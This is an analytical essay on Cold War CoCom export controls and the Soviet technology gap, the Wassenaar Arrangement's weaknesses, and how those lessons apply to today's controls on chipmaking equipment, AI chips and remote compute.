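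The effect of a lost order also depends on who gets it. Caterpillar's lost sales paid for research at Komatsu, in an allied country. An order that Applied Materials loses to Tokyo Electron also funds research in an allied country, and matching Japanese controls would stop Tokyo Electron from taking it. But an order that goes to a Chinese toolmaker such as NAURA helps fund China's own replacement for the banned machine, and matching allied controls would make that outcome more likely.

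## Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

Western companies' lost sales were justified only if the controls hurt the Soviet Union more. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed this test in 1958, writing that export controls should weaken an enemy's armed forces enough to justify their cost. Merton quotes his definition in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* and finds little hard evidence on whether the Cold War controls met this test.

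It is hard to judge whether CoCom worked, partly because "working" could mean several things. The controls may have been meant to stop Soviet forces from matching NATO's, to preserve a Western lead in military technology, or to make Soviet weapons more expensive to develop.

### Military parity

CoCom failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming the West's military equal. Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) rated Soviet technology for tanks, artillery and anti-tank missiles as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better.

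Soviet designers traditionally preferred simple weapons that factories could build with plenty of labour and soldiers could maintain with little training. Such weapons needed few of the advanced computers on CoCom's lists, so an embargo on high technology could do little to stop the Soviet Union from building them in large numbers.

Parity is a harsh standard for judging the controls, though. After 1958 the members mostly restricted goods with a clear military use and allowed other trade. Soviet forces might also have been stronger without the controls.

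### How large was the lead?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the United States led the Soviet Union in electronics by about two to five years. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, he thought the controls had contributed to that lead. American companies would probably have been ahead without the controls, so his estimate doesn't measure how long the controls delayed the Soviets.

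The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints an April 1982 CIA report on the technology the Soviets had bought and stolen. Over ten years they had acquired hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment. The CIA calculated that the equipment and know-how they had acquired, "if combined", could meet all of the Soviet armed forces' needs for high-quality chips, or half of the whole country's needs. Soviet factories may have produced much less than this estimate of potential output. The CIA called the overall military gains "difficult to quantify".

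In a September 1985 report, the Pentagon counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviets had acquired since the early 1970s. It said these acquisitions were largely why the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six years. The report does not show how these numbers were derived.

Six months earlier, the CIA's then-secret study *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. By 1986 the agency had also estimated the gap for the whole semiconductor industry, a figure that Merton cites.

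| Source of estimate | What it covers | American or Western lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | Mainframe computers | 7 to 8 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, September 1985 | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, 4 to 6 years in 1985 |
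| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8 to 9 years |

The Pentagon's figure for 1985 matches the CIA's for microprocessors, but its figure for the mid-1970s is harder to accept. If Mountain was measuring the same thing, the Soviets closed most of a ten-year gap in about three years and then made no further progress. The CIA's list of copied microprocessors doesn't show a shrinking gap. Soviet factories copied Intel's 8080A, from 1973, after five years, and its 8085, from 1976, after seven.

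A first delivery is also weak evidence of how well or in what volume a factory could make the product. The CIA thought counting quality and volume would add at least several years to the American lead. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

The CIA and the Pentagon also disagreed about the future. The CIA expected the Soviets to fall further behind in computers during the rest of the decade. But in 1988 the Pentagon was still warning that the Soviets were using bought or stolen technology to rapidly close the gap in weapons quality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

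Not everyone in the Pentagon attributed Soviet progress to Western technology. CNN Money (1985) reported that the Soviets were catching up in six of the 20 technologies the Pentagon considered most important. Colonel Don Fang, who compared American and Soviet technology for the Pentagon, attributed the gains to 20 years of "aggressive" Soviet research.

### The Farewell documents

The Pentagon's 1985 report drew on material from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence recruited in 1981 and code-named Farewell. Vetrov was an engineer in Directorate T, the KGB unit that collected foreign science and technology, and he evaluated what it had obtained. He photographed about 4,000 documents. They listed what Soviet industry wanted, what it had received and what it still lacked, and they named more than 200 KGB officers working abroad.

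President Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov that July. The Soviet authorities later discovered Vetrov's spying and executed him. Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff and read the documents, tells the story in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article for the CIA's journal.

The Farewell documents showed that the Soviets had a planned system for acquiring technology, which American officials had suspected but could not prove. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, turned requests from weapons designers into a list of items for spies and trade officials to obtain. The Commission usually wanted single items to study or copy. A second programme bought machines in quantity for Soviet production lines, often through smugglers. The Pentagon's claim about the shrinking lead appears in its account of the second programme, so the documents support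 it less directly than *Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests.

It is unclear how successful the collectors were. Weiss says they met two thirds to three quarters of their requests, while the Pentagon put the figure at about a third each year, including requests met only in part. Both could be right if the collectors kept working on old requests until they succeeded, or if Weiss counted only the KGB's share.

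### Why officials may have overstated the losses

Many of the Pentagon's figures for the benefits of Western technology came from the Soviet ministries that had requested it. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their savings to make themselves look important, but it still considered the figures conservative. The KGB's Directorate T had the same reason to exaggerate.

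The totals also included much material of little value. The Soviets collected about 100,000 documents a year, roughly 90 per cent of them unclassified, and used only about a fifth of the documents in military research. More than 5,000 research projects a year "benefited" from Western technology, but it changed the technical approach in only about a hundred. The Pentagon found that the technology made Soviet weapons more sophisticated, but that the basic time needed to put them into service "remains about the same".

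Many of the losses were also outside CoCom's control. Intelligence services helped to obtain about 90 per cent of the material that the Soviets considered most significant. Export licensing can stop a company from shipping a machine, but it can't stop an engineer from photographing secret plans. The Pentagon treated the Soviet search for single items mainly as a problem for counterintelligence and industrial security.

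Some of the stolen technology didn't work. By Weiss's account, he proposed in January 1982 that the CIA use Vetrov's list to supply the KGB with faulty products. He reported that altered chips then ended up in Soviet military equipment, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss was describing the success of his own idea, but if he was right, some of the acquisitions set Soviet industry back.

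Officials were also writing for readers who wanted alarming answers. James Noren, a CIA economist, later recalled an "enormous appetite" in Washington for information on illicit technology transfer, which the agency struggled to measure. At the time, the Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls.

### What evasion cost the Soviets

The clearest sign that controls raised Soviet costs is the size of the Soviet effort to evade them. The Military-Industrial Commission reserved about half a billion roubles a year for buying single items, a sum the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The Pentagon identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that helped divert goods.

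Soviet ministries reported saving about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. The purchasing fund would have totalled about 2.5 billion roubles over five years, more than the reported savings. But the ministries may not have spent the whole fund, and the savings they reported left out capital costs, so we can't tell from these figures whether the programme paid for itself.

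They also don't measure the burden CoCom added. Without controls the Soviets would still have had to pay for Western machines, so the added burden was the smugglers' fees, the delays, and the lack of spare parts and servicing. The Pentagon described the smugglers' prices as "lucrative, but not outrageous". Secret military designs weren't legally for sale, so the KGB would have had to steal them with or without CoCom.

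The Soviets estimated that stolen documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of work, as well as research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. Such gains freed scientists to work on other weapons, so export controls and industrial security together probably hurt the Soviets most when they failed to get the technology they sought.

Merton thinks the strongest indirect evidence that the controls had an effect is how hard the Soviet government lobbied against them. The lobbying suggests the controls were at least a nuisance, although Moscow also had a political interest in dividing the allies.

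### Why having the goods was not enough

Soviet industry often made poor use of the Western technology it obtained. Economists call the ability to use foreign technology and build on it "absorption." Poor absorption is the main alternative to CoCom's export controls as an explanation for the technology gap.

Central planners rewarded factory managers for meeting production targets. A manager who installed a new machine had to interrupt production and retrain workers, and might miss the target. No competitor would take business from a manager who kept the old machine. Managers also had little reason to improve quality if it meant producing less. The CIA added that design institutes and factories coordinated so badly that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before the factory could make it.

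A new factory also depended on suppliers that were no better than before. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed the Soviets a complete plant it had built in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals and found no fault with the Japanese equipment. A Soviet factory had to go through the planners to change suppliers, which Western factories could usually do on their own.

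*Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the economist Philip Hanson found a similar problem in the chemical industry. Soviet producers who imported Western equipment kept depending on foreign suppliers, even for simple instructions. At one plant, managers made British exporters replace the instruction "open valve A" with one to turn the valve three times counterclockwise, using both hands.

Copying kept Soviet industry behind in another way. Soviet engineers couldn't start until they had a Western product to copy, and by the time they had learned to make it, Western companies were selling the next one. The Soviets modelled two generations of mainframes on IBM's and delivered each about seven to eight years after the original. Copying saved them the risk of designing a new computer and gave them access to IBM's software, but it didn't help them catch up.

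Chips became harder to copy as they grew more complex. Engineers had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then work out manufacturing steps that they could not see in the finished chip. American manufacturers also made millions of chips, so they quickly found the steps that caused defects. Soviet factories made too few to learn as fast.

Even imported office equipment could go unused. Merton describes a 1975 survey, taken years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Many of the machines stood idle, and 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Poor management may not have been the only reason. The CIA noted that Soviet officials restricted access to computers because they feared losing control of information, and photocopiers posed much the same danger.

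Galeev and Sastry found evidence in Soviet archives of competition for IBM computers. This competition made imports scarcer for everyone. Some ministries asked several intelligence agencies to get the same model. The Pentagon report supports this, since it found that industrial ministries sent requests through both acquisition programmes.

Difficulty absorbing Western technology did less damage to the Soviet armed forces because they had first claim on talented engineers and good materials. The CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military and civilian projects, and that other users would have to wait. Poor absorption therefore explains the backwardness of Soviet civilian industry better than it explains gaps in weapons technology. The Soviets probably made their best use of Western technology in the weapons programmes that CoCom most wanted to slow.

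### What would have happened without CoCom?

CoCom began work in 1950, before either side had a modern electronics industry, and outlasted the Soviet Union, so researchers cannot compare Soviet progress with and without the controls. They can measure how far behind the Soviets were, but not how far behind the Soviets would have been if free to buy what they wanted.

Experts were correspondingly cautious. In 1981 Hanson judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. In 1986 the CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" one cause of the semiconductor gap, and put more blame on Soviet production and management. According to Noren, the CIA was also sceptical of the controls in most of its other assessments, because the allies often didn't take part and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc.

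Bryant Grinder's sale of ball-bearing machines, which probably helped Soviet missile guidance, shows how hard it is to judge the effect of even one export. The 1982 CIA report concluded that the Soviets could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines, though slowly and with an abnormally high reject rate. They could also have bought slower grinders from other countries, and a few would have been enough for their missiles. The sale probably gave them good bearings sooner and in larger numbers, but refusing it might not have stopped the missiles from becoming more accurate.

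Supercomputers are better evidence that the controls worked. In March 1974 Nixon approved guidelines that banned sales of the largest computers to communist countries. American companies delivered their first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and in 1985 the CIA thought the Soviets still hadn't built one. These machines were large and rare, which made them hard to smuggle. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the lack of a Soviet supercomputer was the most striking sign of how far the country had fallen behind. Weiss credits the 1974 ban for this lag, although he led the study that recommended the ban.

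Even here, Soviet weaknesses contributed. The most promising Soviet design, the Elbrus, could in theory combine up to ten processors, but nearly all the machines that one CIA source knew of had only one processor. The agency suspected problems with the operating system. The Soviets also lacked foreign currency, so they could not have bought many supercomputers even if the West had offered them.

The controls and poor absorption also worsened each other's effects. A factory that struggles with a new machine needs the manufacturer's engineers, spare parts and training, but a smuggled machine usually comes without them. Assigning a fixed number of years of the gap to each cause would therefore be misleading.

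Soviet archives could narrow the range of estimates. The Military-Industrial Commission reported every year on which requests for Western technology its collectors had met and what the ministries said they had gained. Historians could compare weapons projects that received the Western item they had asked for with similar projects that did not. If both finished at about the same time, the missing item probably mattered little. The comparison could be biased, because collectors may have worked hardest for the most important projects.

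Comparing the chemical and chipmaking industries would also help, because Western companies could sell the Soviets much more chemical equipment than chipmaking equipment. If Soviet factories made equally poor use of both, absorption was probably the main problem. If they did much better with the chemical equipment, the controls probably mattered more. But chip technology changed faster, so historians would have to compare each Soviet factory with Western factories of the same period.

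The Soviet experience is an unreliable guide to a country that absorbs technology well, as Lind and Mastanduno believe China does. Such a country gains more from each machine that gets through the controls, and it can learn enough from a few to start making its own. It also loses more from each machine the controls stop, because it would have used that machine well. Controls could therefore harm it more at first than they harmed the Soviet Union, but lose their effect sooner. The West kept much of its lead over the Soviets even where the embargo leaked, because poor management wasted so much of what they obtained. Keeping a lead over a better-managed country would depend more on enforcement.

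## Why Wassenaar replaced CoCom and what it cannot do

CoCom outlasted the Soviet Union by a little over two years, but its members had begun dismantling it before the Soviet collapse. In June 1990, after communist governments had fallen in most of Eastern Europe, they dropped 30 of the 116 categories on the industrial list and agreed to write a new list from scratch. This "core list" took effect in September 1991 and was roughly half as long as what remained of the old one.

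The members also began to treat former targets as possible partners. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia got easier access to Western technology after promising to protect it from diversion, and in 1992 CoCom stopped treating Hungary as a target. That year the members set up a Cooperation Forum to help states of the former Soviet bloc build their own export controls.

According to Casey, many allied governments by then thought CoCom was making it harder to bring Russia into the world economy. Mastanduno predicted in his 1992 history that Western Europe would lose interest in the embargo without "a perceived, direct military threat". On 16 November 1993, all 17 members agreed in The Hague to close the committee. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that they confirmed the decision in nearby Wassenaar the following March and that CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994.

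No replacement was ready, so the members agreed to keep using CoCom's lists, each under its own law, until a new body could take over, which happened on 1 November 1996. During those 31 months, governments still required a licence to export a listed machine tool, but they no longer had to seek approval in Paris before granting one.

### Why the veto disappeared

CoCom's veto over sales ended in March 1994, when the members stopped reviewing one another's exports. Western European governments had put up with American vetoes for more than forty years and now wanted to sell more freely. With the Soviet threat gone, they had little reason to accept a new veto. Russia's admission probably wasn't the cause, because Russia didn't join the talks on a successor until September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia.

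A veto was also impractical because Wassenaar had no named target. CoCom reviewed sales to a short list of communist countries. Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so a veto would have had to cover sales to every country outside the arrangement, including Brazil and Indonesia. CoCom had struggled in 1985 with the applications for China alone.

Russia's entry ruled out a return to CoCom's system. A veto would have let Moscow stop an American or French sale to a third country, and every request for approval would have shown Russian officials what Western companies were selling and to whom.

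The United States did get the other participants to accept a few countries as targets informally. Lynn Davis, a senior State Department official, said in 1996 that every participant had a policy against selling arms and sensitive technology for military use to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that the United States had insisted on this. China was not on the list. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, recalls that the founders could leave China out because it was then a small producer. He describes Wassenaar as a merger of two projects from the first Bush administration, one among the G7 countries on dual-use goods and one among the permanent members of the UN Security Council on conventional arms.

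Wassenaar's first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off without agreement. When it resumed in July, 33 countries approved the founding document. Some in Washington had hoped to combine all the export control regimes into one, but American agencies did not want to give up control of their own policy areas. John Holum, a State Department adviser, told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM."

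### How the rules differ

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep militarily useful technology from communist states | Prevent destabilising build-ups of arms through openness and restraint |
| Target | The Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | No named state |
| Membership | 17 at most, all American military allies | 42, including Russia since the start and India since 2017 |
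| List changes | Every member had to agree | Every member has to agree |
| Licence decisions | Any member could block another's most sensitive sales | Each government decides alone |
| Information sharing | Members saw sensitive requests before the sale | Members report refusals, and some approvals, afterwards |
| Secrecy | Closed meetings and unpublished lists | Public lists and rules, but confidential exchanges between governments |

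In both bodies a single government could block a change to the list. Only in CoCom could it block another member's export.

Suppose Germany refuses to let a company sell an advanced laser to a buyer in a country outside the arrangement. If the laser is on Wassenaar's Sensitive List, Germany must report the refusal within 60 days, normally with the buyer's name and the reason. The buyer then orders the same laser from an Italian company. Italy may approve the sale despite Germany's refusal, and has up to 60 days afterward to tell the other members, by which time the laser may have arrived. In CoCom, Germany could have blocked a comparable sale to a target country.

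Casey writes that governments must consult the member that refused a sale before they approve it, but the founding document requires only notice afterward. For less sensitive items, members report refusals only twice a year, in a summary that need not name the buyer, and they don't have to announce when they approve a sale another member refused.

These reports cover only sales to countries outside the arrangement. Russia is a member, so a government that refuses to sell it a listed item has no duty under these rules to tell the others. When a government refuses a Chinese buyer, however, it reports the refusal to all members, including Russia. That gives allies a reason to share their best information about Chinese buyers elsewhere.

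Russia also takes a looser view of the dual-use list. Russia and Ukraine regarded it as a "reference list" to help them choose which goods to control, according to a footnote in the 2015 edition of the founding document. France held the same view until 2009.

In 2001 the US Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes, partly because one member could sell what another had refused to sell. That July a Commerce Department official said he was exploring separate arrangements among a few key countries. The attacks of 11 September turned Washington's attention to terrorists, a problem that suited a broad organisation that targeted no particular state, and in December the members added counterterrorism to Wassenaar's stated purposes.

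### New controls without Russia

Russia's power to block list changes mattered much more after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western countries began trying to cut off its supplies. Western members proposed controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other new technologies, but could not get them adopted. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025) blames Russia's behaviour for the export control regimes agreeing only a limited number of changes in 2024.

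Some members responded with plurilateral controls, which a few like-minded states adopt in parallel outside the established regimes:

| Date | Who acted | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment |
| 2023 | Spain | Quantum computers and related equipment |
| 2024 | Britain, Canada and France | Quantum computers and chip technology |
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and 3D printing of metals |
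| November 2025 | All 27 EU members | A common set of entries on quantum and chip technology |
| December 2025 | Britain | Entries similar to the EU's |
| November 2026 | All 27 EU members | More chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips |

Several governments set almost the same threshold for export controls on quantum computers, starting at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum processor. They had evidently agreed on the wording beforehand, but they published it as national law and said little about where the number came from. CoCom used a similar method in its early years.

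The American rule of 2024 rewards countries that have equivalent controls by letting exporters send them many of the newly controlled items without a licence. The Commerce Department judges equivalence item by item, and the first countries to qualify included Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and several EU members. The bargain resembles section 5(k) in the 1980s and the exemption for partners in the 2022 controls on Russia.

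When governments set export controls separately, their lists can differ. Casey cites a September 2022 study by the economist Ricardo Hausmann and two colleagues, who compared American and European bans on exports to Russia. Of the product categories that either side had restricted, about half were on both lists, about 31 per cent were on the European list alone and 19 per cent were on the American list alone. The governments spent the following year bringing the lists closer together. A standing committee could have compared the lists before they took effect.

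The new controls avoid Russia's veto over the control list, but they don't restore the veto CoCom members had over each other's sales. The licensing benefit doesn't give participants the right to see one another's pending cases, let alone block them.

### How the EU found a way round

The EU does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, though every member state except Cyprus does. The EU's common control list traditionally followed the international regimes, so an item that Russia blocked at Wassenaar also stayed off the EU list. A member state could still control the item on its own, but it then faced the risk of Chinese retaliation alone. Rogowsky, in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026), found that Dutch officials grew anxious about the Netherlands being the only EU country openly targeting China and pressed for a common European approach.

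The solution depended on a careful reading of Article 17(1) of the EU's export control regulation, which lets the Commission update the list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. The article does not explicitly require the whole regime to have adopted those commitments. A January 2024 Commission white paper suggested using it for items that a few countries had blocked, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*.

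The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Wassenaar itself had arguably agreed to nothing, but the Commission went ahead, and the new entries took effect on 15 November. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the step "vital for the economic security of European companies", according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. Britain scheduled similar entries for 16 December, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

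The Commission used the same method in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists additions including equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, machines that clean wafers one at a time, and some advanced computing chips. European factories make few such chips, so the chip entry mainly affects those that pass through Europe on their way to another buyer.

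This method is slower than a national decision. In 2025 nearly six months passed between the member states' notice and the new controls. The European Parliament and the member governments also have up to two months to object to each update before it takes effect. *Check your material master*, by the software company AEB, reports that the Commission announced the 2026 additions on 14 September and that they took effect on 20 November, which gave foreign buyers time to stock up. The method also relied on all 27 governments accepting the commitments, so it may have replaced Russia's veto with a possible veto by Hungary or Malta.

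### Does allied law stop at the Wassenaar list?

The 2023 Dutch and Japanese export controls are evidence against CSIS's claim that neither government can control items that aren't on the Wassenaar list. If the claim were true, Russia, which can veto additions to the list, could in effect decide what ASML may sell to China, and a new coalition would be useless until both countries changed their laws.

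Wassenaar's rules don't support the claim either. The founding document requires members to control the listed items but does not forbid them from controlling others, and it leaves every measure to "national discretion". In 2003 the members adopted a statement of understanding on controlling unlisted dual-use items.

EU law directly provides for national control lists. Article 9 of the export control regulation covers lists that member states draw up themselves, and Article 10 lets other member states require a licence for the listed items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. The Netherlands could therefore control ASML's immersion machines in 2023 through a ministerial regulation. CSIS itself notes in the same article that EU member states "retain the authority to develop and enforce their own export controls".

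Japan also needed no new statute, because its trade ministry could introduce the controls by amending an order under the existing foreign trade law. Japanese officials had long preferred to follow the international regimes as a matter of policy, but they changed that policy.

The CSIS argument makes more sense as a description of politics. A minister who adds a Wassenaar item can tell Beijing that the country is keeping an international commitment, while one who acts alone has to defend the choice at home and may face retaliation. CSIS also expects joining a small regime for lithography equipment to require long work in both legislatures. The 2023 controls didn't require that, but they left each government in charge of its own licences. An agreement that let Washington or Tokyo block a Dutch licence would go much further, and the Dutch parliament would surely want a say.

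American law can fill some of the gaps. Wolf said in 2022 that some allies resent the foreign direct product rule, while others privately welcome it because they share the American concern but lack the legal authority or political will to act. The rule lets them tell China that the decision was not theirs. But they would have no controls of their own if the United States changed its policy.

### What Wassenaar still does well

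Wassenaar still produces a detailed list that governments with very different policies can use. The members agreed some changes to it in 2025, even with Russia among them, and the EU adopted those changes in 2026. Countries outside the arrangement also borrow from the regimes' lists to meet their duty under a 2004 UN resolution to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups.

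The list also gives officials and exporters a common technical language. Even the EU's new entries use its categories. In 3B501, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production equipment. If each country described the same machine differently, exporters could look for the most convenient definition, and customs officers would struggle to compare cases.

The refusal notices help governments that already want to cooperate. A small licensing office that learns another country has refused a buyer can ask why before it decides. Members have also agreed guidelines on enforcement, company compliance programmes and electronic transfers of know-how. Their experts stay in informal contact with the other regimes on technical questions, according to the WTO.

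Negotiating export controls depends on specialists who attend the meetings and know the equipment. CSIS reported in 2026 that the American export control bureau had restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost many of the experts who had negotiated earlier agreements. A smaller coalition would need these experts too.

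## Which parts of CoCom carry over to AI chips and models

Most of what CoCom controlled was physical goods that companies had to build and ship. AI also depends on physical goods, as well as on computing power rented over a network and files that anyone can copy. CoCom's methods suit some of these much better than others, and China is a harder target for them than the Soviet Union was.

### Chipmaking equipment

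A lithography machine is the closest modern match to Toshiba Machine's propeller mills. It is large and expensive, and the manufacturer's engineers have to install it. ASML sells only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year, so officials could know where each one is. But size alone doesn't guarantee that officials will notice a machine, since Western intelligence apparently missed the propeller mills.

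Lithography is in one respect easier to control than machine tools were, because a Chinese chipmaker that is refused an extreme ultraviolet machine has no other supplier. When Washington refused to let an American company sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, the Soviets could buy French ones. Etching and deposition tools are more like those presses, since American, Japanese and Chinese companies all make them.

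The machines also need continuing service, which smugglers can't easily provide. The largest gap in today's controls is the older immersion lithography machines, the most advanced that Chinese factories can still buy. The MATCH Act would ban these sales.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, cites machine tools as a warning, arguing that tighter US controls after the propeller affair drove American toolmakers out of business. He probably puts too much blame on the controls, because Japanese companies had been taking those toolmakers' customers for years. But any toolmaker that loses Chinese orders while a competitor keeps them does face the risk he describes.

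### AI chips

AI chips are much harder to track because, although each has a serial number, manufacturers make them by the million and a board carrying one fits in a suitcase. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that a single change in American policy could let up to a million chips go to China. Together, they would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

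The change came in January, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. They now consider each application, if the exporter meets several conditions:

- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
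- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other countries.

CoCom's members also attached conditions to computer sales, which concerned what the buyer did with the machine. Control Data, for example, offered to station a technician in China. The first two conditions in the H200 rule are instead meant to protect American supply.

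By the end of May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any because Chinese regulators had not approved the purchases (investingLive, *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows*, 2026). CoCom never faced a target country that turned down goods its members were willing to sell.

The Megaspeed case shows how little a licence requirement achieves if officials don't know who the buyer is. McGuire (2026) recounts the case in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to Chinese companies abroad. About three weeks later, a new Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from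 Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought chips worth billions. The sellers needed no licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

Other companies kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped. McGuire suspects one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because American export controls don't cover sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States.

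Senators asked Jensen Huang on 3 December how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, gave no figure. He said he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting chips, which the company denies. If Nvidia can't or won't supply the number, investigators will have to reconstruct it from its customers' records, one data centre at a time.

### How to score a chip

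Export rules need a measurable line between the chips they cover and the rest. The main American measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of each number in bits)

The formula multiplies by two because engineers count a multiplication and an addition as separate operations. An H200 can perform 989.5 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers:

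2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers, the chip does half as many steps, each on numbers twice as long, so the score stays the same. Nvidia advertises twice the speed used in the formula because it assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, and the formula does not count that shortcut.

An H100 has the same score, because the H200 differs from it mainly in memory. The arithmetic can be checked against the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each.

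BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets its main threshold at a performance score of 4,800, and an H200 scores more than three times that. A second test, based on performance per unit of chip area, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine. Under the January 2026 rule, chips that score below 21,000 can get case-by-case review for export to China if their memory bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, which suggests that officials set the limit to include it.

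The memory limit exists because the score leaves out a lot, including memory speed, which matters a great deal when a chip is running a finished model. Nvidia's H20 scores only about 2,400, but its memory is faster than an H100's. A company can therefore design a chip that scores low but does well at the work customers want.

CoCom had similar trouble with computers. By about 1990 an ordinary desktop computer could perform ten million operations a second, as many as the computer Kissinger had refused Deng in 1975. In its 1991 core list, CoCom adopted a more elaborate measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which the United States kept after the committee closed. Between 1996 and 2002 American presidents raised the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia from 7,000 MTOPS to 190,000.

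Raising the MTOPS limit did not correct a flaw in the measure itself. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that an interagency group found MTOPS did not properly distinguish specialised supercomputers from ordinary computers built with cheap processors. Officials replaced it with a formula that gives more weight to the specialised designs. The limit under that formula started at 0.75 units and had reached 70 by 2023.

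Buyers could also get around the MTOPS limits by combining weaker machines. CEPA's article lists this as the first failure of the limits, and India's PARAM had shown in 1991 that it could work. AI makes the problem worse because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. With enough money, electricity and engineering skill, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

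Like CoCom's officials, today's officials must either control a growing range of ordinary products or let the target country have better chips. In 2023 the threshold of 4,800 was about 30 per cent of an H100's score. The 2026 threshold of 21,000 is nearly 60 per cent of the Nvidia B200's score of about 36,000. The comparison is rough because the two thresholds have different legal effects, but the United States has loosened its policy on the chips China may buy faster than chips have improved.

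### Renting chips abroad

CoCom's members could ask where a computer would be installed and who would use it. But a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia never takes delivery of any hardware, and for years American export law did not treat such rentals as exports. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

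During the consultation on the first chip controls, one company warned BIS that China could run its work on computers in other countries, even Wassenaar members. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was considering a response. By February 2026, renting such computers had become "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

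BIS (2026) responded in November with a rule that it said was written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

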